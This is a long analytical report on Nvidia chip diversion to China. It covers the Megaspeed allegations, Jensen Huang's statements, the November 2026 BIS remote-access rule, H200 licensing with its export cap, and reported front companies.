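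In mid-November 2025, Nvidia reported that its inventory checks had turned up nothing out of place. By its account, US officials had also answered, when the company asked them, that it did not have to drop Megaspeed as a customer. A month later, Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not give a number. Its later claim that the allegations were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year" rests largely on these checks, which cannot support it.

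Nvidia was already worried about Southeast Asia. Fortune (2025) cites a December 2024 report that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to verify that customers there still had the servers they had bought. The request suggests that Nvidia relied on its partners to check, as it did with Lenovo and Hao Global.

In November 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged an intimate relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. He resigned on November 12, and the board reinstated him eleven days later. The relationship created a conflict of interest in Nvidia's checks, because the staff who had to decide whether Megaspeed was trustworthy worked for a man who was close to the person running it. Super Micro's compliance team allegedly faced a similar problem with Liaw, but prosecutors accuse Liaw of deceiving his colleagues, and nobody has produced evidence that Jensen Huang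 interfered with a check.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, did call Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, in late summer 2025 to ask whether the bureau had played a role in Singapore's detention of her, Stanciuc reports. About a year later, he told a White House official that she was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she made out. Singapore, however, found that she had been chief executive, chair and a main controller. Teter also said that Nvidia had stopped doing business with the company because of bad publicity about her, according to a person familiar with the call. The government's timeline implies a different reason for the ban, since Nvidia acted a month after investigators asked for its records.

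### Huang's statements in May 2025 and December 2026

Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He argued that Nvidia's biggest systems weigh almost two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack. The argument was weak because smugglers use air freight. Six months earlier, a courier had collected Hsu's 60 boards from a Lenovo warehouse.

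The claim was also hard to defend. Singapore had charged three men in February with fraud over servers, and its minister had discussed the case at a press conference. Nvidia had tried and failed to verify the Thai customer behind English's order in early 2024, and reportedly alerted law enforcement. Huang may have meant that nobody had proved a chip had reached China, as opposed to an attempt to send one there. But in the same month, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed.

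Huang was more careful in his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. In the written version, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he did not repeat that there was no evidence of diversion. He testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was sending them on to China or would do so, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Like the senators, he had seen the recent reports that raised more questions, and he wanted to find the answers. He said Nvidia would keep investigating and would cooperate with any government inquiry.

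In his defense, he also argued that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply fully. He said Nvidia employs a global team to assess sales and look for red flags, and has developed software to detect smuggling. It has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, along with a board committee on national security and export controls. Its chief security officer will report directly to him. But he had come to recognize that no company could stop smuggling alone, and he asked for a partnership with the government.

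US officials suspect that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. Jensen Huang testified that he had not believed she was a spy and that the government had never warned him about her. He denied ever giving her sensitive or confidential information. He also apologized for his affairs and conceded that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics.

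Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang at the hearing of having "repeatedly lied" to the public and to investors to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The public record shows that his claim was much too confident, but it doesn't show what he knew in May 2025, which Warren would need to establish to prove that he lied.

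His later statement describes what Nvidia believed, but the EAR also cover what a seller had reason to know, and a chief executive's sincere belief does not show what his staff knew. The statement is also about customers Nvidia sold to, whereas most of Megaspeed's early chips came from Aivres.

### Aivres and a Shanghai company's chips in Indonesia

Aivres also made a sale that shows how a Chinese company could use the newest Nvidia chips without anyone smuggling them. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Aivres had sold 32 server racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telephone company, for about $100 million. Each rack held 72 Blackwell chips, or 2,304 in total, which works out to roughly $43,400 a chip. Indosat's customer for the computing power was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai.

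Nothing in that report implies that the racks left Indonesia. The deal went through several steps, and the law treated each one separately:

| Step | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Aivres buys chips inside the United States | No license | No license |
| Aivres ships the racks to Indosat in Indonesia | No license, provided that Indosat kept them | License, because of the destination |
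| Indosat gives INF Tech access to them | No license | License, because of the amount of computing power |
| INF Tech takes its finished models to Shanghai | Generally no license | Generally no license |

If INF Tech had bought the racks itself, the headquarters rule would have required a license to ship them to the same building. INF Tech got much the same benefit by paying a company that could buy them freely. This is indirect diffusion without leakage, because Chinese users gained computing power but no chip reached China.

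Chinese companies could also use chips abroad without a network connection. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centers and take the models home. Malaysia said it was verifying the report. Carrying drives may be quicker than sending that much data over the internet, and the legal position was about the same either way.

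Nvidia has defended such rentals as part of a strategy to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to Thairath. Huang's first principle in his Senate statement was similarly that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips abroad keeps writing software for them, and part of its money goes to an American supplier. A government that changes its mind can also cut off access to rented chips more easily than it can recover a smuggled chip.

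Critics see this as a loophole because they think the controls are meant to limit what Chinese companies can compute, and a model trained in Jakarta is just as capable as one trained in Shanghai. Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's Republican chairman, called reports of Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand "unacceptable." The critics have the better argument about the law's effect before November 2026, because a rule based on who owns a server is a poor way to limit who can use it. It is harder to know whether cutting off rentals helps the United States in the long run, because that depends on how soon Chinese chips could replace the rented ones.

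### The doubt about the headquarters rule after May 2025

For a year, it was uncertain whether the headquarters rule still applied. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 replaced the existing country-based requirements with a worldwide one, which made a separate requirement for Chinese-owned buyers unnecessary. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion rule, but it did not restore the old text, so an exporter could argue that the headquarters rule was no longer in force. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a "lack of clarity" from then on about which parts of the Diffusion rule remained valid.

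BIS rejected that argument in its May 31, 2026 guidance, which reaffirmed that sending controlled chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary requires a license. In November the bureau again wrote that such a license is required "at present", and it called its new limits on remote access a logical extension of that control. On the bureau's reading, the requirement never lapsed, so exporters who shipped without a license in the meantime broke the law.

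Morrison Foerster, whose clients include companies that have to follow these rules, is less sure. It calls some of the November rule's assertions about the legality of earlier data center projects "significant but contestable." BIS could still impose a civil fine on an exporter who shipped during that year under a reasonable reading of unclear rules, though a jury in a criminal case might well acquit.

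Critics of the administration say the delay let Chinese companies stock up on chips through their foreign subsidiaries. One estimate puts the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. That could be right, since 200,000 chips at Hsu's average price would cost about $4.6 billion, roughly what Megaspeed alone spent. But no public record confirms the estimate, and it would be hard to confirm from customs data, which list the importer but not its ultimate parent. Some of these chips may also be counted in estimates of smuggling, although a chip in a Chinese subsidiary's Malaysian data center has not been smuggled into China.

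### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access in mid-November, days after Huang's resignation. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An agency doesn't usually announce that others wrote its rule, and the wording fits Bessent's complaint that Commerce had been too slow.

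The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a license to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. A shipment to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt if the exporter reports it.

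An exporter who names a buyer in Kuala Lumpur must now apply for a license, so BIS can investigate the buyer before the servers ship. Earthmade and ALX both allegedly used Malaysia and Singapore in this way, and the Thai order for 750 servers would also have needed a license.

The rule also creates a new control on how buyers use the chips. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that gives companies with headquarters in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to a "significant" amount of computing power. The limit is 12,000,000 TPP, the measure of chip power that BIS uses elsewhere in its rules:

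12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

At eight GPUs per server, 760 H100s fill 95 servers, which would cost about $27 million at the price Earthmade allegedly paid. INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips amount to almost seven times the limit, even at the B200's rating. The GB300s that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 amount to more than 50 times the limit.

The limit applies to a single data center or to a group of "linked" ones, whose networks let them work as a unit, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one large cluster between two buildings. The control also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center operator in Japan buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, it needs a license at that point, even if it had no part in the original export.

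Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions." BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule allows some of this business to continue under supervision. The rule also requires data centers and chip exporters to check their customers thoroughly, including their direct and indirect owners. This requirement is closer to a general duty to ask questions than anything in the older rules, but it applies only to sales with a foreign element.

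### What the November rule leaves open

A data center in the United States can still rent controlled chips to a Chinese company. The license requirement applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so it does not cover deliveries within the United States, even though the rule's text refers to data centers "wherever located." The rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers." BIS also said in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network is not in itself an export of the computer.

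An American data center is less worrying because the government can subpoena its operator and order it to stop, and nobody can secretly truck its servers across a border. But these advantages only help if somebody is monitoring the rentals, and the rule doesn't require routine reports to BIS on how much computing power Chinese companies rent in the United States. The rule also makes rentals in Southeast Asia harder, which gives those customers a reason to look for American providers instead.

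The limit leaves room abroad as well. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of work by H800s, which compute as fast as H100s. A cluster just under the limit would need

2,788,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,670 hours,

or about five months, for the same work. A company could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would not help much with training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for answering users' questions, where each group of chips can work alone.

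BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos and products that a person sees online, because it reasons that they don't pose the same threat. But they run on the same hardware as other AI, and a social media company could switch its chips in an afternoon from recommending videos to training a language model. The operator would then need a license, but BIS could hardly detect the change from outside the data center.

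One weakness of the exemption for American buyers is that a front company in the United States could try to use it. Hao Global, Janford, ALX and Earthmade, the companies in the earlier cases, were all in the United States. If a front company in Texas claimed to be building a data center in Malaysia, the main obstacle would be the exporter's report. The report would at least give investigators a name and a place to visit, and it works best if BIS checks soon after delivery, before the servers can be moved again.

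The rule doesn't restrict what a Chinese company takes home after training. It formally removed the Diffusion rule's separate control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that allow others to run it, but BIS had never enforced that control. The engineers with the hard drives would now have trouble getting access to enough chips, though they could generally still fly home with any model they had trained.

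### The Remote Access Security Act and the affiliates rule

Congress could deal with American data centers by giving the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) power to regulate remote access to chips. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would do this, in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), a notice BIS published on November 9, still described the bureau's authority under the export control statute as covering exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and did not mention remote access. The November rule also relies throughout on movements of chips, an awkward design that BIS would not have needed if it could regulate access directly. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

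The November 9 notice concerned a separate gap, in the Entity List. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the list's restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. Before that, a listed company's subsidiary generally escaped the restrictions unless BIS had named it too, so a company could get around a listing by setting up a new subsidiary. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, and has extended the suspension until January 10, 2027.

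The suspension of the affiliates rule limits the effect of Megaspeed's own listing. BIS named seven companies, so a new Megaspeed subsidiary in a country outside the November rule would not automatically be covered. An exporter who found out that the goods were really for Megaspeed would still need a license. Restoring the affiliates rule would cover such a subsidiary, but it would not affect Aivres's purchases inside the United States or a new company that Megaspeed's owners set up in their own names, because the rule counts only shares that a listed company holds.

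## Licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China

Since January 2026, Chinese companies have had a legal way to buy a powerful Nvidia chip directly, because BIS now considers licenses for the H200. That chip made up almost half of Alan Hao Hsu's order from Lenovo. By November, BIS had approved nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips for China. Far fewer arrived, largely because the Chinese government restricted them, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping them.

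### The H20 in 2025

The H20, Nvidia's slower chip for the Chinese market, had already gone through a similar cycle. After the US government imposed a license requirement in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on H20s it could no longer sell. In July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the United States should sell China enough chips to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. Some lawyers doubted that this was legal because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

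China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia on July 31 to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, and only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October, when US policy again allowed sales.

### The December 2025 decision and the GAIN AI Act

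On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent. He excluded the newer Blackwell generation and its successor, Rubin. The announcement still went much further than the H20 decision. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100, so its TPP is also about 15,800. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* describes it as more than six times as powerful as the H20.

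Congress had been considering tighter limits on chip sales to China. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final bill that December.

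The bill was aimed more at shortages than at smuggling, and it could have unintentionally helped smugglers. A front company in Texas would have looked like an American customer with a claim to be served first, unless the seller found out who was behind it.

### The chips that qualify

The new policy took effect on January 15, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that meet two limits. TPP must be below 21,000, and memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. According to the manufacturers' specifications, three leading chips compare with those limits as follows:

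| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. It seems to have set the limits with them in mind, since the MI325X is within about 100 points of the TPP limit. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which excludes any new chip Nvidia might design for China alone.

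Under case-by-case review, BIS and the other reviewing agencies can still refuse an application that meets every condition, and an application without the required certifications faces a presumption of denial. The new policy also applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, which is a stricter standard than it would face for the same chips in Shanghai.

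### Testing in the United States before export

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but under the rule the chips must go to the United States for testing by an independent laboratory before going to China. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It tests a sample of the chips, which it chooses itself.

Routing the chips through the United States also lets the government collect its 25 percent. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the United States charges a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the country, before they go on to China. A tariff on imports is probably easier to defend under the Constitution than a share of export revenue.

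The laboratory confirms the chip's TPP, its memory and the speed of its links to other chips. The test would catch an exporter who shipped a more powerful chip than the license allowed, but it can't expose a false customer or destination, which was the usual problem in the earlier cases. BIS could have used the test to record every chip's serial number, so that inspectors in China would have a list to check against, but the rule doesn't require this.

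### What the Chinese recipient has to promise

The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military use or for a company on the Entity List, and that such users will not get remote access to them. The exporter won't be running the data center, so much of this depends on the recipient, which must describe its know-your-customer procedures and physical security. The exporter passes this description on to BIS. If the recipient rents out computing power, the application must also list the intended remote customers from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran.

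Some of the conditions cover what customers make with the chips. A recipient that rents out computing power may not share the weights of a model trained on the chips with anyone not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees. In January 2026, this was stricter than any rule that applied to a Chinese company renting Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

The weakness is that the recipient is the main source of information about itself. The failed Thai order for 750 servers had the same weakness, because Tommy Shad English signed the certificates for his own customers. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but US officials can inspect a data center in China only if the Chinese government cooperates. Even an honest recipient may struggle to know who is using its chips, because a large cloud company has thousands of customers, and a military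 institute could rent computing power through a firm with an innocent-sounding name.

### The 50 percent cap

BIS also limits how many chips can go to China. For each product, the exporter has to show that the total TPP exported to China and Macau will be no more than half the total TPP shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The count runs from the product's first commercial shipments in the United States to the date of the license application.

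Suppose that Nvidia has shipped one million H200s for American use:

1,000,000 × 15,800 = 15.8 billion TPP

50 percent of 15.8 billion = 7.9 billion TPP

7.9 billion ÷ 15,800 = 500,000 H200s

Every H200 has the same TPP, so the cap equals half the number of H200s in American use. It can rise but not fall, because the American total is cumulative. The cap was a real constraint on demand in early 2026. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for delivery that year, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters figures cited by Quartz. Under the cap, filling those orders would have required more than four million H200s in American use.

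A separate condition, similar in aim to the GAIN AI Act, requires the exporter to certify that the sales will not delay any American order or use factory capacity needed for American customers. The exporter makes that judgment itself, whereas the bill would have given American customers priority by law.

The cases of domestic diversion expose a flaw in the formula, although nobody has reported that it has affected a license. If a front company in the United States buys H200s and says it will use them there, the seller will count them as American sales. Suppose that 20,000 of the million H200s in the example went to front companies that sent them all to China. The correct American total would be 980,000, and the cap 490,000. A seller who didn't know the chips had left would report one million and be allowed to export 500,000. China would then have 520,000 H200s, equal to 53 percent of the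 number actually in American use.

Each smuggled chip therefore raises the seller's export cap by half a chip. The effect would be small in the known cases. If Lenovo had delivered all 3,160 of the H200s that Hsu ordered, they would have raised the cap by 1,580. A seller that learns the chips have left the country must take them out of the count, because only chips for use in the United States qualify. But Nvidia sells mostly to server makers and may never find out. Nvidia would also have to subtract the chips that American server makers export to Europe and Asia, and an error there could matter more than smuggling.

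### Licenses and deliveries in 2026

ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reports that by early February the State Department was holding up license approvals and pressing for tighter terms. By mid-May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, for up to 75,000 chips each, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. None had received a chip, which Brookings attributed to Beijing's continuing objections.

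ETO reports that early in the year Beijing authorized 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance together, and was considering whether to make buyers take a quota of Chinese chips with every order. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that "very few" chips had been shipped and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

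Larger deliveries began in August under case-by-case Chinese import licenses. By then the US licenses reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips per company, but James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the obvious place for those chips because it is outside mainland China's customs area. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a US license for China covers deliveries there but not to Singapore.

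On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control statute to publish the license application records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips and approvals for more than 879,000. *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (Mark, 2026) breaks the approvals down into 579,868 Nvidia chips and 300,000 AMD chips. If all the Nvidia chips were H200s, the cap would have required at least 1.16 million H200s to be in use in the United States.

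Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba and two other approved buyers, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some were added only after BIS had approved their licenses. The listing mainly restricts business with the Pentagon and does not itself bar a company from buying chips. BIS applies its own definition of a military end user.

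### Nvidia's China revenue and the chips in Hong Kong

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. That would be about 100,000 H200s at the roughly $23,500 each that Hsu was paying. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, including $107.6 billion from data centers, so the licensed sales were about 2 percent of either figure. In the previous quarter, they were below 1 percent of data center revenue, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026).

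On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no plans to ship more. She gave no reason. Now財經台's *英偉達停止向中國出貨Hopper晶片 冇交代原因* reports that Nvidia's revenue forecast of about $130 billion for the current quarter includes no licensed sales to China. Jensen Huang returned as chief executive six days after Kress's statement, but Nvidia doesn't appear to have announced that shipments will resume.

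Nvidia's wider business in China had already shrunk. China accounted for 9 percent of Nvidia's sales in fiscal 2026, down from 13 percent a year earlier, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). Mills also reports that Nvidia's share of China's AI server chips fell from roughly 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2025, when Chinese companies supplied 41 percent. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing turned away most H200s because it would rather build demand for its own chip industry, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

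Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with the others. At Hsu's price, the chips would be worth $14 billion, almost six times Nvidia's H200 sales to China in their best quarter. There would also be more of them than BIS had approved, even without counting the roughly 10,000 that several large internet companies had each already received. Reuters's sources may have been describing the chips that companies had permission to buy. If 600,000 H200s really are in Hong Kong, someone needs to track them, because they are only a short drive from the mainland.

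### The approved company with an empty office

In November 2026 several outlets reported that the Commerce Department had approved H200 sales to a Chinese company whose Beijing office appeared vacant. All of them relied on one New York Times investigation of November 7, by Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026), published in Turkish as *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*. The company, New Matrix, was 17 months old. At its registered address, in an industrial park on the edge of the city, the reporters found a bare gray shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the company.

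Some retellings changed New Matrix's role from assembler to buyer. Mills wrote that Commerce had approved sales to New Matrix, and Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* also describes it as a buyer. In the original report, the administration allowed New Matrix to build H200s into AI computers. An assembler handles chips for other customers, and there is no published figure for how many New Matrix may handle. Approving an assembler is hardly less worrying than approving a buyer, because an assembler with no visible premises would be well placed to send servers to someone other than the licensed customer.

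Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the corporate records of companies connected to Wise Road and its founder, according to the summary in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). BIS put Wise Road, a private equity firm, on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told The New York Times that New Matrix may be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper. The records show a connection between people, but they don't prove that Wise Road controls New Matrix, and neither the analysts nor the Times showed that any chip had been diverted.

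New Matrix was the second such case. In September the Times had found an apparently unused office at Maginfra, another approved company. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List whose American arm supplied many of Megaspeed's chips. Mast's committee says Nvidia's applications relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts," which Mark identifies as New Matrix and Maginfra. Mark also reports that every application rated the risk of diversion as "low," but he doesn't say who made the rating.

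A BIS spokesman replied that the bureau carefully reviews all applications for national security risks. He added that it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Both measures address violations after they happen, and in the reported reply he did not say what BIS checked before it approved New Matrix or whether anyone visited. Nvidia's spokesman said it made no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology, and pointed out that China strictly limits H200 imports. Those limits reduce the number of chips at risk, but Washington does not control them.

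BIS could have refused the license without proof of ownership, because it can weigh any connection it finds suspicious in a license review. It may have rushed the decision. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). He sometimes did so over other agencies' objections, according to a summary of that report, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). These accounts are anonymous, and none ties the pressure to New Matrix.

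### Whether legal sales reduce smuggling

Some supporters of licensed sales argue that such sales take business from smugglers. A company that legally buys an H200 gets a warranty and technical support, while Nvidia says it doesn't support or repair smuggled products. At similar prices, a sensible buyer would choose the legal chip.

The H200 could have replaced most of the data center chips in the Hao Global, Janford and Earthmade cases, which were of the same generation or older. But the Super Micro indictment and the Taiwanese case also involve Blackwell chips, which customers in China can't get under the January policy. Companies on the Entity List and military users can't legally get the H200 either, and they have the strongest reason to use smugglers.

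The H20 offers a rough test from before the change. It was on legal sale in China when Hsu began buying in October 2024, at a reported price of $12,000 to $15,000. His customers still paid for H100s at about $22,500 each. Even at the lower H20 price, they were getting far more computing power for their money:

H20: $12,000 ÷ 2,370 ≈ $5.06 per point of TPP

H100: $22,500 ÷ 15,800 ≈ $1.42 per point of TPP

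Legal sales of a much weaker chip evidently don't end demand for stronger smuggled ones, though some buyers may have settled for the H20 instead of looking for an H100.

Smuggling continued after the H20 became unavailable, and it may have grown. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after the April decision. It also found that the B200 was especially popular, selling for roughly 50 percent above the US price. Losing the H20 may have driven some customers to smugglers, but many B200 buyers would probably have wanted that chip anyway, because it has 15 times the H20's TPP and was only then becoming widely available.

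There is less evidence from after January 2026. Nobody appears to have published comparable black-market prices for the months before and after H200 deliveries began, and those deliveries lasted only a few months. Separate prices for the H200 and the B200 would be the most useful. If legal sales displace smuggling, the markup on smuggled H200s should fall while the markup on B200s stays about the same. A fall in both would suggest another cause, such as better Chinese chips or more computing power for rent abroad.

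The effect may be weak even for the H200. A smuggler who buys in the United States avoids the tariff, which adds as much as $5,900 to the cost of a chip imported at $23,500. More importantly, a legal sale needs permission from both governments. A Chinese company that Beijing has told to buy domestic chips can't get a licensed H200, but a smuggled one evades both Chinese customs and American controls.

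Many Chinese companies also had a third choice, renting chips abroad. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on barred Blackwell chips, and quotes an export lawyer, Dan Fisher-Owens, who thinks the training may have taken place in data centers abroad. The article doesn't explain how anyone established such a broad claim. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that November's rule on remote access could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data center revenue next year. Licensed sales to China at their October pace would bring in less than $10 billion a year. If the forecast is roughly right, Chinese customers were getting far more computing power from Nvidia chips in other countries than from the H200s they could legally import.

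## How Nvidia and AMD promote their chips and software in China

Nvidia had nearly 4,000 employees in China in January 2026, when it could legally sell few of its best chips there. Its staff develop software and help Chinese customers use its products, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, visits often. AMD, its American rival, does similar work on a smaller scale. This promotion is legal, but it may sustain demand that smugglers then meet. Nvidia argues that stopping would hand the market to Huawei, the Chinese company that makes the country's leading AI chips.

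### Visits, trade shows and local staff

On his first trip to mainland China after the pandemic, Huang danced in a flowered shirt at a staff party in Shanghai, according to TechNode's *Nvidia CEO makes first post-pandemic visit to China* (2024). Nvidia said he met no officials. In January 2025 he spent about a week with employees in three Chinese cities and missed President Trump's inauguration, according to TechNode's *Nvidia CEO celebrates Lunar New Year with employees* (2025).

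Huang's visit to China in July 2025, his third that year, was openly commercial. He went to Beijing for the China International Supply Chain Expo, a trade fair run by a state body. US senators had urged him to avoid companies under export restrictions, TechNode's *Nvidia CEO to visit Beijing for media briefing and supply chain expo* (2025) reports. Nvidia's stand at the expo had a robot dog that ran on an Nvidia computer, and Huang gave a speech in Chinese wearing a Tang suit, according to China Youth Daily's *Nvidia is committed to the Chinese market, with Jensen Huang in Beijing* (2025). After meeting officials, he said the company was "doing our best" to serve China, Catterall (2025) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'doing our best' to serve China*. He also signed fans' leather jackets and praised Huawei, AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles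 mount* (2026) reports.

Huang returned to Shanghai on January 23, 2026, eight days after the new policy on H200 sales took effect. He inspected a new office and was due to attend staff parties and supplier events. Sources cited in *Nvidia CEO visiting Shanghai as US eases curbs on H200 chips* (Ma, 2026) said he would also meet key Chinese clients. In June he praised China's engineers and developers in a video address to the next supply chain expo.

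Nvidia's workforce in mainland China grew from about 3,000 people in January 2024 to nearly 4,000 in January 2026. More than 2,000 of them work at a research and development center in Shanghai, according to TechNode's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visits China, inspects new Shanghai office* (2026). Salespeople are therefore probably a minority.

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, spoke in Beijing in March 2025 at a conference on AI-equipped personal computers. AMD had designed a slower data center chip, the MI308, for China. When Washington began requiring a license for that chip in April, AMD expected to lose up to $800 million.

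### Lobbying for access

Nvidia has lobbied Congress against tighter limits, including the GAIN AI Act, but Huang's direct access to the president has probably mattered more. He met Trump shortly before his July 2025 trip to Beijing, around the time the government promised to license the H20. While there, he played down his part in that decision, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO downplays role in lifting US ban on chip sales* (2025).

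In May 2026 Huang accompanied Trump to a summit in Beijing, though he hadn't planned to go. *黄仁勋，最新涉华表态！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻, quotes him as saying that Trump phoned that morning and insisted, so he packed in a hurry and flew to Alaska to board Air Force One. When Huang briefly lost his job that November, Trump called him twice. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

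AMD benefited from the same policy change. In August 2025, it agreed to the same 15 percent payment as Nvidia in exchange for MI308 licenses.

### Programs for startups and developers

Nvidia runs a free program for startups called Inception, which has a Chinese branch and takes no shares in its members. It gives them technical advice, training, discounts on hardware and introductions to investors. The company's Deep Learning Institute offers courses and certificates in programming its chips. Nvidia also has a network of partners, mostly server makers and cloud companies, that build and sell systems based on its products.

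At the July 2025 expo, Huang said more than 1.5 million developers in China were building on Nvidia's platform, according to TechNode's *Nvidia CEO makes third visit to China this year* (2025). If that figure is right, there are about 375 developers for each Nvidia employee in the country, so most developers must learn from free documentation, university courses and one another.

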